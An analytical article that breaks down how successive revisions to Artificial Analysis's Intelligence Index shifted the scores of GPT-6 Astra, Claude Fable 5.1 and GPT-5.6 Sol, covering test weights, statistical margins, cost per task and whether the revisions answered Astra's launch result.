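| GDP.pdf | +5, later +4 points | – | +0.50 | +0.40 |
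| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | +19.2 points | – | – | +1.92 |
| AutomationBench-AA | about +8.5 points | – | – | +0.43 |
| Sum of these tests | | +1.7 | +3.5 | +5.7 |
| Published lead | | 0 | +4 | +6 |

The fall in the hallucination rate from 92% to 51% is the largest item and accounts for much of the lead in September. It accounts for only 0.4 points of the increase, because it was already worth 1.6 points in version 4.1.1.

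In version 4.1.1, Astra was 1.7 points ahead of Sol on the listed tests, but the two models had the same overall score. Astra must have lost about that much on the other tests, most likely on τ³-Banking. People who compared the models on launch day quoted 51 for Astra and 58 for Sol on Artificial Analysis's Agentic Index, a separate average of agentic tests. If that average consisted of GDPval-AA v2 and τ³-Banking, Astra was 12 to 14 percentage points behind Sol on τ³-Banking. At a weight of 14%, that is a loss of 1.6 to 1.9 Index points, close to the 1.7 points to be explained. The estimate depends on second-hand figures and a guess about which tests were in the average, but the close match makes it unlikely to be far off.

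With this estimate, the four-point rise in version 4.2 divides roughly as follows:

- The two new tests added 1.1 points, 0.6 from AA-Briefcase and 0.5 from GDP.pdf.
- New weights on tests with published differences added 0.7 points. More than half of that came from the extra weight on not hallucinating, and 0.2 came from halving the weight of GDPval-AA v2.
- The cut in τ³-Banking's weight from 14% to 5% added another 1.1 to 1.2 points, if the estimate is right.
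- About one point remains. It could come from rounding, from the regraded tests or from CritPt, whose weight rose by four percentage points.

The new weights accounted for more of the change than the new tests when τ³-Banking is included, at about 1.8 points compared with 1.1. The order reverses if only the published differences are counted.

Version 4.3 did not change the weights, so its effect came from the changes to the tests. Replacing Terminal-Bench 2.1 increased Astra's lead over Sol by 1.8 points. Adding AutomationBench-AA increased it by 0.4, and removing τ³-Banking by another 0.6 or 0.7. After a small loss on GDP.pdf, the total is about 2.8 points, compared with a published increase of two. Because the published totals are rounded, the true increase could be anywhere from just above zero to just under four.

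### Where Astra did worse than its predecessor

GDPval-AA v2 had the largest weight in version 4.1.1, and Astra scored 45 Elo points lower on it than Sol, the model it replaced. A gap that size means a judge would prefer Astra's work to Sol's about 44% of the time. Artificial Analysis noted that Astra took 24 turns per task, compared with 45 for Sol and 60 for Fable 5.1 and Opus 5. It didn't say that the short runs caused the lower rating, but a model that stops early has less time to check and polish its files.

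The results on AA-Briefcase fit that explanation. Astra had better rubric results than Sol and a higher rating for analysis, but a lower rating for presentation, where Sol still led all models. The overall rating combines all three, so it doesn't show these differences.

Halving the weight of GDPval-AA v2 helped Astra slightly. At the old weight of 20%, the test would have reduced Astra's lead over Sol by another 0.2 points, which would have changed Astra's place in version 4.2 only if the scores were very close. The smaller role of τ³-Banking probably helped Astra several times as much.

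### How Astra caught up with Fable 5.1

Astra was five points behind Fable 5.1 in version 4.1.1, two behind in version 4.2 and level with it in version 4.3. This gap is harder to break down because, although Artificial Analysis published many of Fable 5.1's results on 1 September, its articles on Astra mostly compare that model with Sol.

| Test | Astra minus Fable 5.1 | v4.1.1 | v4.2 | v4.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
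| AA-Omniscience, non-hallucination | +21.6 points | +0.86 | +1.08 | +1.08 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | −1.5 points | −0.24 | −0.15 | – |
| GDPval-AA v2 | −45 Elo or worse | −0.45 or worse | −0.23 or worse | −0.23 or worse |
| AA-Briefcase | −9 Elo or worse | – | −0.07 or worse | −0.07 or worse |
| GDP.pdf | +7, later about +5 points | – | +0.70 | about +0.5 |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | +7.1 points | – | – | +0.71 |
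| AutomationBench-AA | +6 to +20 points | – | – | +0.3 to +1.0 |
| Published lead | | −5 | −2 | 0 |

Two of the rows give minimum gaps, and the real gaps may be much larger. Fable 5.1 had the highest GDPval-AA v2 rating that Artificial Analysis had measured, and Astra was about 45 points below Sol, so it was at least that far below Fable 5.1. On AA-Briefcase, Astra ranked behind Opus 5, which had been nine points behind Fable 5.1, so Astra's gap was at least nine points.

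The articles don't give Astra's results on Humanity's Last Exam, CritPt, AA-LCR, SciCode or τ³-Banking, or its exact accuracy on AA-Omniscience. Artificial Analysis says only that Fable 5.1 scored higher on SciCode. Most of the original five-point gap must come from these tests, because the first three rows of the table nearly cancel out. These tests and GPQA Diamond together had 60% of the weight, so Fable 5.1 must have led by an average of nearly nine percentage points across them.

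Even these incomplete figures show that the new tests didn't cause most of the change in version 4.2. Astra's better result on GDP.pdf was worth 0.7 points, but it lost some of that on AA-Briefcase, so the two tests together contributed at most 0.6 of the three points Astra gained on Fable 5.1. New weights on the first three tests in the table contributed at least another 0.5. That leaves nearly two points for tests without published figures, and the cut in τ³-Banking's weight is again the most likely source.

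In version 4.3, the new Terminal-Bench was the main cause. Astra went from slightly behind to seven percentage points ahead, a change of almost 0.9 Index points. AutomationBench-AA added between 0.3 and 1.0, and removing τ³-Banking may have added a little more, but the lower GDP.pdf result subtracted perhaps 0.2.

### Rounding and chance

A rounded score of 53 can mean anything from 52.5 to just under 53.5, so two models with that score may be almost a full point apart, and the published scores don't show which is ahead. In version 4.2, the gap between scores of 57 and 55 could be anywhere from just over one point to just under three.

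Chance adds to the uncertainty, because a model's result usually changes when the same test is repeated. Artificial Analysis gave the 95% confidence interval of earlier versions of the Index as less than ±1%, which could mean one Index point or 1% of the score (about half a point for these models). The tests have changed since, so the figure may no longer apply.

A rough calculation gives a similar margin for version 4.3. Terminal-Bench 4.0 has 198 runs, and for a model that succeeds in 59% of them, the standard error is

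√(0.59 × 0.41 / 198) ≈ 3.5 percentage points

At a weight of 10%, that is an error of 0.35 Index points. The 500 attempts on GDP.pdf contribute about 0.2 and the 350 on CritPt about 0.25, if the model solves a third of the problems. Independent errors combine as the square root of the sum of their squares, so these three tests alone give a 95% margin of about ±0.9 points. The other tests widen that margin. AA-Briefcase has 15% of the weight but only 91 tasks, each attempted once, and an error of 40 Elo points on it would move the Index by 0.3 points. The margin is therefore at least ±1 for the whole Index and about ±1.5 for the difference between two models.

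The calculation treats all attempts as independent, which they aren't, so a second run of the Index would probably differ by less than the calculated amount. But the tasks are also a sample. A different set of 66 terminal tasks or 91 office tasks could favour a different model, and repeating the Index on the same tasks wouldn't show that.

With a margin of ±1.5 points, the ranking looks like this:

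- The tie in version 4.3 is a real tie in the sense that the Index can't separate the two models.
- Fable 5.1's lead in version 4.2 was probably real, though not certainly.
- Astra's second place in version 4.2 was doubtful. It had 55 points and Opus 5 had 54, so the two could easily have changed places in another run.
- Astra's six-point lead over Sol in version 4.3 is far too large to be chance.

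GPT-6 Astra's smaller gap to Fable 5.1 is somewhat more certain than the models' individual ranks, because Artificial Analysis reused most of their old results in the new versions, and reweighting fixed results adds no randomness.

Fable 5.1's scores at different effort settings also show how little one point means. The model scored 53 at both max and xhigh, the setting below max. Under version 5 of the Index, Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.1* lists 49 at max and 50 at xhigh. More reasoning may have hurt the model slightly, but chance could produce the same result.

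### Other reasonable weights

The choice of tests and weights affects the ranking more than chance does. In version 4.3, the non-hallucination part of AA-Omniscience has a weight of 5% and gives Astra 1.1 points over Fable 5.1. A buyer who checks every answer might leave that part out. If the other weights are then increased in proportion, Fable 5.1 leads by about one point.

Equal weights for the ten tests would have the opposite effect. AutomationBench-AA would count for 10% instead of 5%, which would give Astra another 0.3 to 1.0 points. Cutting AA-Omniscience from 15% to 10% would take away up to 0.4 points. AA-Briefcase, on which Fable 5.1 is ahead, would also lose weight. Astra would probably lead by up to a point, unless it did much worse than Fable 5.1 on AA-LCR, whose weight would double.

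The harness matters about as much. If each model ran Terminal-Bench 4.0 in its own lab's harness, Fable 5.1 would gain about 0.7 Index points relative to Astra. That could put Fable 5.1 ahead by 54 to 53, or both scores could still round to 53.

Artificial Analysis also publishes indexes for particular industries, which use mostly the same tests in other combinations. In Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra vs. Claude Fable 5.1*, which uses version 4.3.2, Fable 5.1 leads on each of the four industry indexes it lists for both models:

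| Index | GPT-6 Astra (max) | Claude Fable 5.1 (max) |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence Index | 53 | 53 |
| Finance and accounting | 55 | 56 |
| Strategy and operations | 57 | 60 |
| Legal | 59 | 60 |
| Healthcare and medical | 52 | 58 |

None of these four indexes includes Terminal-Bench 4.0, SciCode or CritPt. The healthcare index includes a test on long medical records that the Intelligence Index doesn't, which may explain some of the six-point gap. The one-point leads in finance and law are too small to mean much, but a consulting firm would have some reason to prefer Fable 5.1 if price didn't matter.

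In October, for version 5, Artificial Analysis removed GDPval-AA, SciCode and AA-LCR from the Index and gave 30% of the weight to two new tests, one of changes to real software projects and one of scientific work in a terminal. Astra scores 57 in this version, seven points more than Fable 5.1's best setting. At max, Astra was five points behind Fable 5.1 on 3 September and eight points ahead less than two months later. This 13-point change is many times the margin of error in any single version.

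Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, has its own composite score. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* reports that Astra ranks first with 166, ahead of Fable 5.1 with 164 and Sol with 162. The points aren't comparable with those of the Intelligence Index, but the order is closer to versions 4.3 and 5 than to version 4.1.1. The article also reports that Astra has a record score in mathematics, while Fable 5.1 leads in software engineering by 167 to 164. Version 4.3 has no test devoted to mathematics, so Astra's strongest subject adds little directly to its score there.

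### What the same score costs

In version 4.3, an average task cost $3.26 with Astra and $7.63 with Fable 5.1, both at max effort, making Astra 57% cheaper. Under version 4.1.1, Artificial Analysis had put Fable 5.1 at $3.76 per task, so the new tests and weights roughly doubled its cost.

Astra and Fable 5.1 have the same list prices, $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens. Astra is cheaper per task mainly because it averages 27,000 output tokens, compared with 78,000 for Fable 5.1. That output costs about $1.35 per task for Astra and $3.90 for Fable 5.1, which explains more than half of the gap in total cost. Most of the rest should come from input, since a model that takes more turns has to reread its earlier work more often.

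Rereading tokens that are already in the cache costs $0.25 per million with Fable 5.1, a quarter of Astra's price. For a job with a long shared context and short answers, the difference in cost could therefore be much smaller than in the Index.

Comparing both models at max also flatters Astra a little, because Fable 5.1 has the same rounded score at xhigh for less money:

| Effort setting | Astra: score | Astra: cost per task | Fable 5.1: score | Fable 5.1: cost per task |
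|---|---|---|---|---|
| max | 53 | $3.26 | 53 | $7.63 |
| xhigh | 52 | $2.31 | 53 | $5.98 |
| high | 51 | $1.73 | 51 | $3.91 |
| medium | 50 | $1.54 | 49 | $2.98 |
| low | 46 | $0.82 | 47 | $2.37 |

Fable 5.1 costs at least $5.98 to score 53 points, and Astra reaches the same score for 55% of that. The cost difference is still large, and unlike the tie, it doesn't depend on a fraction of a point. When both models run at medium effort, Astra scores one point more than Fable 5.1 and costs about half as much.

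List prices are a poor guide to the cost per task. Opus 5 costs half as much per token as Astra, but at its max setting it uses 73,000 output tokens per task, nearly three times as many as Astra. Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.1 vs Claude Opus 5* gives its cost at that setting as $5.86 per task and its score as 51 points.

Astra scored six points higher than its predecessor, Sol, but cost about 64% more than Sol's $1.99 per task. On 29 September, Artificial Analysis (2026) placed OpenAI's new GPT-6.1 Sol one point below Astra at $0.72 per task, less than a quarter of Astra's cost.

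## Whether the revisions were a response to the Astra result

On 3 September, Artificial Analysis reported that Astra scored no higher on the Index than GPT-5.6 Sol, the model it replaced. The next day the company changed the tests, and Astra moved up to second place. Some readers concluded that the company had changed the Index because the result looked wrong. Artificial Analysis says it had been working on the changes for months.

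### The criticism

Many of the critics were anonymous commenters in online discussions, so their posts show how the revision looked to outsiders, not what happened inside the company. The mildest complaint was that the update gave OpenAI a boost and would have looked better if it had been released before Fable 5.1 and Astra. Others suspected that the company had rushed out the update because the Index disagreed with users' experience and with other benchmarks. One of them thought the old Index was clearly bad but called this way of fixing it unscientific.

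The tie with Sol wasn't simply an error. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, an article on a technology news site, preserves the results as Artificial Analysis first published them. Astra hallucinated far less than Sol and gained about 80 Elo points on long office projects, which the Index didn't yet include. But it lost roughly as many on GDPval-AA v2 and did worse on banking support, scientific Python and long-context reasoning.

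The four tests on which Astra did worse than Sol then lost weight, as a percentage of the Index:

| Test | v4.1.1 | v4.2 | v4.3 | v5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPval-AA | 20 | 10 | 10 | – |
| τ³-Banking | 14 | 5 | – | – |
| SciCode | 8 | 10 | 10 | – |
| AA-LCR | 6 | 5 | 5 | – |
| Total | 48 | 30 | 25 | 0 |

On its own, this table looks bad for Artificial Analysis. These tests made up nearly half of the Index when Astra came out, and Artificial Analysis removed them less than eight weeks later.

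But all four tests are public, and the company was cutting public tests in general to make room for private ones. In version 4.2, the four lost 18 of their 48 percentage points, or 38%. The other three public tests (Terminal-Bench 2.1, Humanity's Last Exam and GPQA Diamond) lost 14 of 34, or 41%. So the first revision, at least, didn't single out the tests Astra had done badly on, and it even gave SciCode more weight.

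### Changing a measure after seeing a result

A revision can introduce a bias even if the new tests are good. Suppose a model deserves 60 points, and any sound set of tests gives it either 58 or 62 with equal probability. If the publisher keeps the first set when it gives 62 but tries another when it gives 58, the model's average score is

½ × 62 + ½ × 60 = 61

That average is one point too high, even though every set of tests was sound. It would have been 60 if the publisher had always switched to a second set or had never switched.

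The company's main defence, made when it announced version 4.3, was that each change "stands on its own merits". That may well be true, but it answers only part of the criticism. A publisher usually has more defensible changes available than it makes at any one time, and the latest results can still influence which ones it picks and when.

Artificial Analysis can't ignore results altogether, because it needs them to see that a test is saturated. One commenter noted that scientists also improve their methods after seeing their results, and suggested that the company commit to a fixed update schedule, so that it would revise the Index on set dates whether or not the latest ranking looked odd.

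A fixed schedule for revisions would have prevented the argument about timing. The Index has never had one, judging by its published version history. Version 2.0 lasted almost six months, version 2.1 one day and version 4.1.1 about four weeks. With a schedule, though, a saturated test might have to stay in the Index until the next revision date. A schedule also wouldn't stop Artificial Analysis from choosing weights after seeing all the results. Artificial Analysis could address that by announcing new weights before it tests the next big model, or by showing old and new scores side by side for a few months.

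Another option is a rule based on how hard a test is, regardless of who is ahead. Before Astra came out, the newsletter datamager proposed replacing any test that the leading models are likely to saturate within six months. It counted a test as saturated once top models were expected to score above 90%. By its forecasts, GPQA Diamond was already saturated and Terminal-Bench 2.1 would be by about October, so the rule supports two of the three removals in September. It doesn't support removing τ³-Banking, which datamager expected to remain useful past 2028.

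### The company's reasons

When Artificial Analysis released version 4.2, it said it had been planning and building parts of version 5 for months. It said it had held back updates to keep the Index stable through recent launches, but models were now improving so fast that it wanted to release some of the changes early.

The evidence for the months of preparation is good. All four tests added to the Index in September existed before Astra came out: AA-Briefcase since June, GDP.pdf and AutomationBench-AA since July, and Terminal-Bench 4.0 since August. It would have been hard to run two new tests on the leading models, correct AA-LCR's answer key and regrade SciCode in a single day. The company probably had more than a day to react, though, since it seems to have tested Astra before launch.

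The weights, however, take only minutes to change. They probably contributed more than the new tests to the lead Astra opened over Sol in version 4.2. The announcement doesn't say when the company chose them.

The claim about holding back updates partly fits the dates. Fable 5.1, Muse Spark 1.3 and Astra got their first Index scores on 1, 2 and 3 September, and the revision followed on the 4th. But a pause that ends the day after a launch does little to keep scores stable. Most people probably see the launch-day scores, and these were out of date within three days.

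The timing is unlikely to be pure coincidence. Artificial Analysis says it timed the update around the launches. Between October 2025 and June 2026, a model set a new record on Epoch AI's index about every six weeks, so a revision on a random date would rarely fall on the day after such a launch. Artificial Analysis doesn't discuss whether it would have released the same update on the same day if Astra had scored 66.

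Earlier revisions were also released close to model launches. Version 4.1 came out a week after Claude Fable 5, and versions 2.1 and 2.2 came out on 5 and 6 August 2025, just before GPT-5. If the company had again revised the Index before a major release, there would have been much less to argue about.

### Favouritism or repair

The critics' suspicion could be that Artificial Analysis wanted to help OpenAI, or that it wanted to fix a result it considered implausible.

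Little evidence suggests that Artificial Analysis wanted to help OpenAI. Fable 5.1 was still first in version 4.2, and Anthropic's models led AA-Briefcase, which received more weight than any other new test. The two revisions also lowered the score of Sol, OpenAI's cheaper model, by 14 points and left it behind Muse Spark 1.3 and three Claude models.

Repair is harder to rule out, because it required a gap between Astra and Sol, and the revisions produced one. Artificial Analysis knew that AA-Briefcase would help create this gap, since it had reported Astra's gain of about 80 points on that test on launch day. Halving the weight of GDPval-AA v2 also helped Astra. If Astra was about 80 Elo points behind Sol on GDPval-AA v2 at launch, as TNW's account implies, that deficit lowered its Index score relative to Sol by 0.8 points at the old weight. On 9 September the company put the deficit at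 about 45 points, which lowered the score by only 0.2 points at the new weight. The new weight and the smaller deficit therefore gained Astra about 0.6 points on Sol, somewhat more than the 9 September figure alone suggests. The deficit may have shrunk because of the improved sampling in version 4.2.

Nothing in this establishes a motive. 

It seems unlikely that Artificial Analysis deliberately favoured OpenAI, but it quite possibly revised the index in response to a result that looked wrong. That wouldn't have to be dishonest, since a flagship model that only ties with its predecessor is a good reason to check whether the tests still work. Dated drafts of the version 4.2 weights would settle much of the question.

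### The rewritten article

Artificial Analysis made the dispute harder to follow when it rewrote its Astra article on 9 September. The new version still reports the drop on GDPval-AA v2, but omits the original 61 points and the losses on τ³-Banking, SciCode and AA-LCR. Readers now have to look for those in articles such as TNW's.

The scores on the company's Coding Agent Index changed too. According to TNW, Astra had 67 points at launch and Fable 5.1 had 70. In the rewritten article, both have 62.

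OpenAI also edited several figures in its launch post. In response, Vincent Sunn Chen of Snorkel AI suggested that companies should say what changed when they revise a published score, which would be a good norm for evaluators too.

### A comparison with Epoch AI's index

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) is a useful comparison because a different organisation produces it by a different method. It put Astra two points ahead of Fable 5.1 and four ahead of Sol. Epoch AI's *AI in math* dates that comparison to 16 September, but commenters discussing Astra's original result had already noticed that the two indexes diverged.

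*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), the paper behind the ECI, describes a model similar to item response theory, a set of statistical methods from educational testing. These methods make it possible to compare students who sat different exams. In simplified form, the ECI assumes that

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a × (C − D)))

Here C is the model's capability, D is the test's difficulty and a is how steeply scores on the test rise with capability. Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains that these values are estimated together from the results of many models on many tests.

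Two invented tests show how this works. Both have a slope of 0.2, but one has a difficulty of 140 and the other 160.

| Model | ECI | Expected score, easy test | Expected score, hard test |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 166 | 99.5% | 77% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 164 | 99.2% | 69% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 162 | 98.8% | 60% |

The easy test is saturated, so it provides almost no information about which model is best and has little influence on the ranking. Adding the hard test doesn't lower any model's ECI, because the low scores count as evidence that the test is difficult. The same addition would lower every model's score on the Intelligence Index.

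Nobody sets the weights by hand, but Epoch AI still chooses the tests, looking for ones that are diverse, economically valuable, unsaturated and widely used. It leaves out tests with Elo ratings. A model needs results on only four tests to get a score, and some results come from the models' developers, who may pick the flattering ones. The two indexes also aren't fully independent, since Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks* lists GDPval, Humanity's Last Exam and an older Terminal-Bench.

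The margins of error are also wide. Epoch AI gives GPT-5.5 Pro a score of 161.7, with a range from 159.0 to 164.9. If the September models have similar margins, Astra's two-point lead over Fable 5.1 is weak evidence that Astra is the more capable model. Its four-point lead over Sol is stronger evidence, though not conclusive.

The ECI therefore suggests that Astra was better than Sol and that version 4.3 correctly placed it close to Fable 5.1. It can't show why Artificial Analysis made the changes. If a company adjusted its tests until they gave the result it expected, and that expectation was correct, its results would also agree with other measures.

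### Version 5 as a later check

In September, Artificial Analysis described its changes as early parts of version 5 and promised a higher private share. Version 5, released on 27 October, included all four tests added in September, which together had 35% of the weight. The private share rose to 60%, mainly because of the coding test FrontierCode 2.0. If the September tests had been an improvised response to Astra, the company might well have dropped some of them.

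Astra came second in the new version with 57 points, eight more than Fable 5.1 at max effort. According to Artificial Analysis, it led with 63% on Terminal-Bench-Science, a test of scientific work in a terminal, and with 72% on the harder CritPt problems. It also scored 64% on HLE-Diamond, the cleaned-up version of Humanity's Last Exam, compared with 60% for Fable 5.1.

So Astra's rise didn't depend on the particular mix of tests in version 4.3. But version 5 is a weak check on the company's neutrality, because the same people chose the tests and weights, and they had known Astra's strengths and weaknesses for more than seven weeks. One change, halving the weight of GDP.pdf, did go slightly against Astra, which had led on that test in September.

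### What a broken time series costs

Because of the revisions, the best score on the Index has gone up and down since 2025, although the models kept improving:

| Date | Version | Highest score |
|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | 2.2 | 69 |
| Before January 2026 | 3.0 | 73 |
| January 2026 | 4.0 | about 50 |
| June 2026 | 4.1 | 60 |
| 1 September 2026 | 4.1.1 | 66 |
| 4 September 2026 | 4.2 | 57 |
| 7 September 2026 | 4.3 | 53 |
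| 27 October 2026 | 5 | 58 |

The first figure comes from datamager, and the drop from 73 to about 50 from VentureBeat, which reported on version 4.0.

The revisions cause a problem for anyone who selects models by a fixed minimum score. In August, a company that required at least 50 points could have chosen Qwen 3.8 27B, which had 52. In version 4.3, only four models reached 50, all from Anthropic or OpenAI.

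The gaps between models also change from version to version. The best open-weights model, meaning one whose developer publishes or plans to publish it for download, was three points behind the leader in version 4.3 and 12 points behind in version 5. Much of that difference came from the tests, so it doesn't show that open models suddenly fell behind. The average cost per task also rose between these versions, by 91% to $6.24 for Astra and by 71% to $13.04 for Fable 5.1.

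Old scores are also hard to find. Artificial Analysis no longer showed earlier leaderboards, so datamager had to recover them from the Internet Archive.

### What the Progress Index repairs

Artificial Analysis launched a second measure, the Progress Index, alongside version 5. Artificial Analysis says the new index uses item response theory to put models released years apart on the same scale. Its *AI Trends* uses the Progress Index to chart progress over time, while the Intelligence Index still ranks current models.

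The approach should work for the general drop in scores. When datamager tried a similar method on four versions of the Intelligence Index, models remeasured with a new set of tests stayed within 1% of their earlier scores. The same version change moved the official scores by 30% on average.

However, it requires models with scores on both old and new tests. Artificial Analysis still runs GPQA Diamond, τ³-Banking and IFBench on new models, which helps to link the recent versions. It has retired older tests such as MMLU-Pro and AIME 2025, so comparing a model from 2024 with one from late 2026 may require several intermediate models, and the errors from each step can add up.

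The Progress Index also can't remove the effect of choosing different tests. If every model does worse on a new test, the method treats the test as hard and leaves the models' estimated capabilities unchanged. But if one model does better on it than its other results predict, that model's estimated capability rises. A consistent scale would have prevented most of the shared drop in September. Astra could still have gained on Fable 5.1, though, and people could still have argued about whether Artificial Analysis had chosen the new tests to help Astra.
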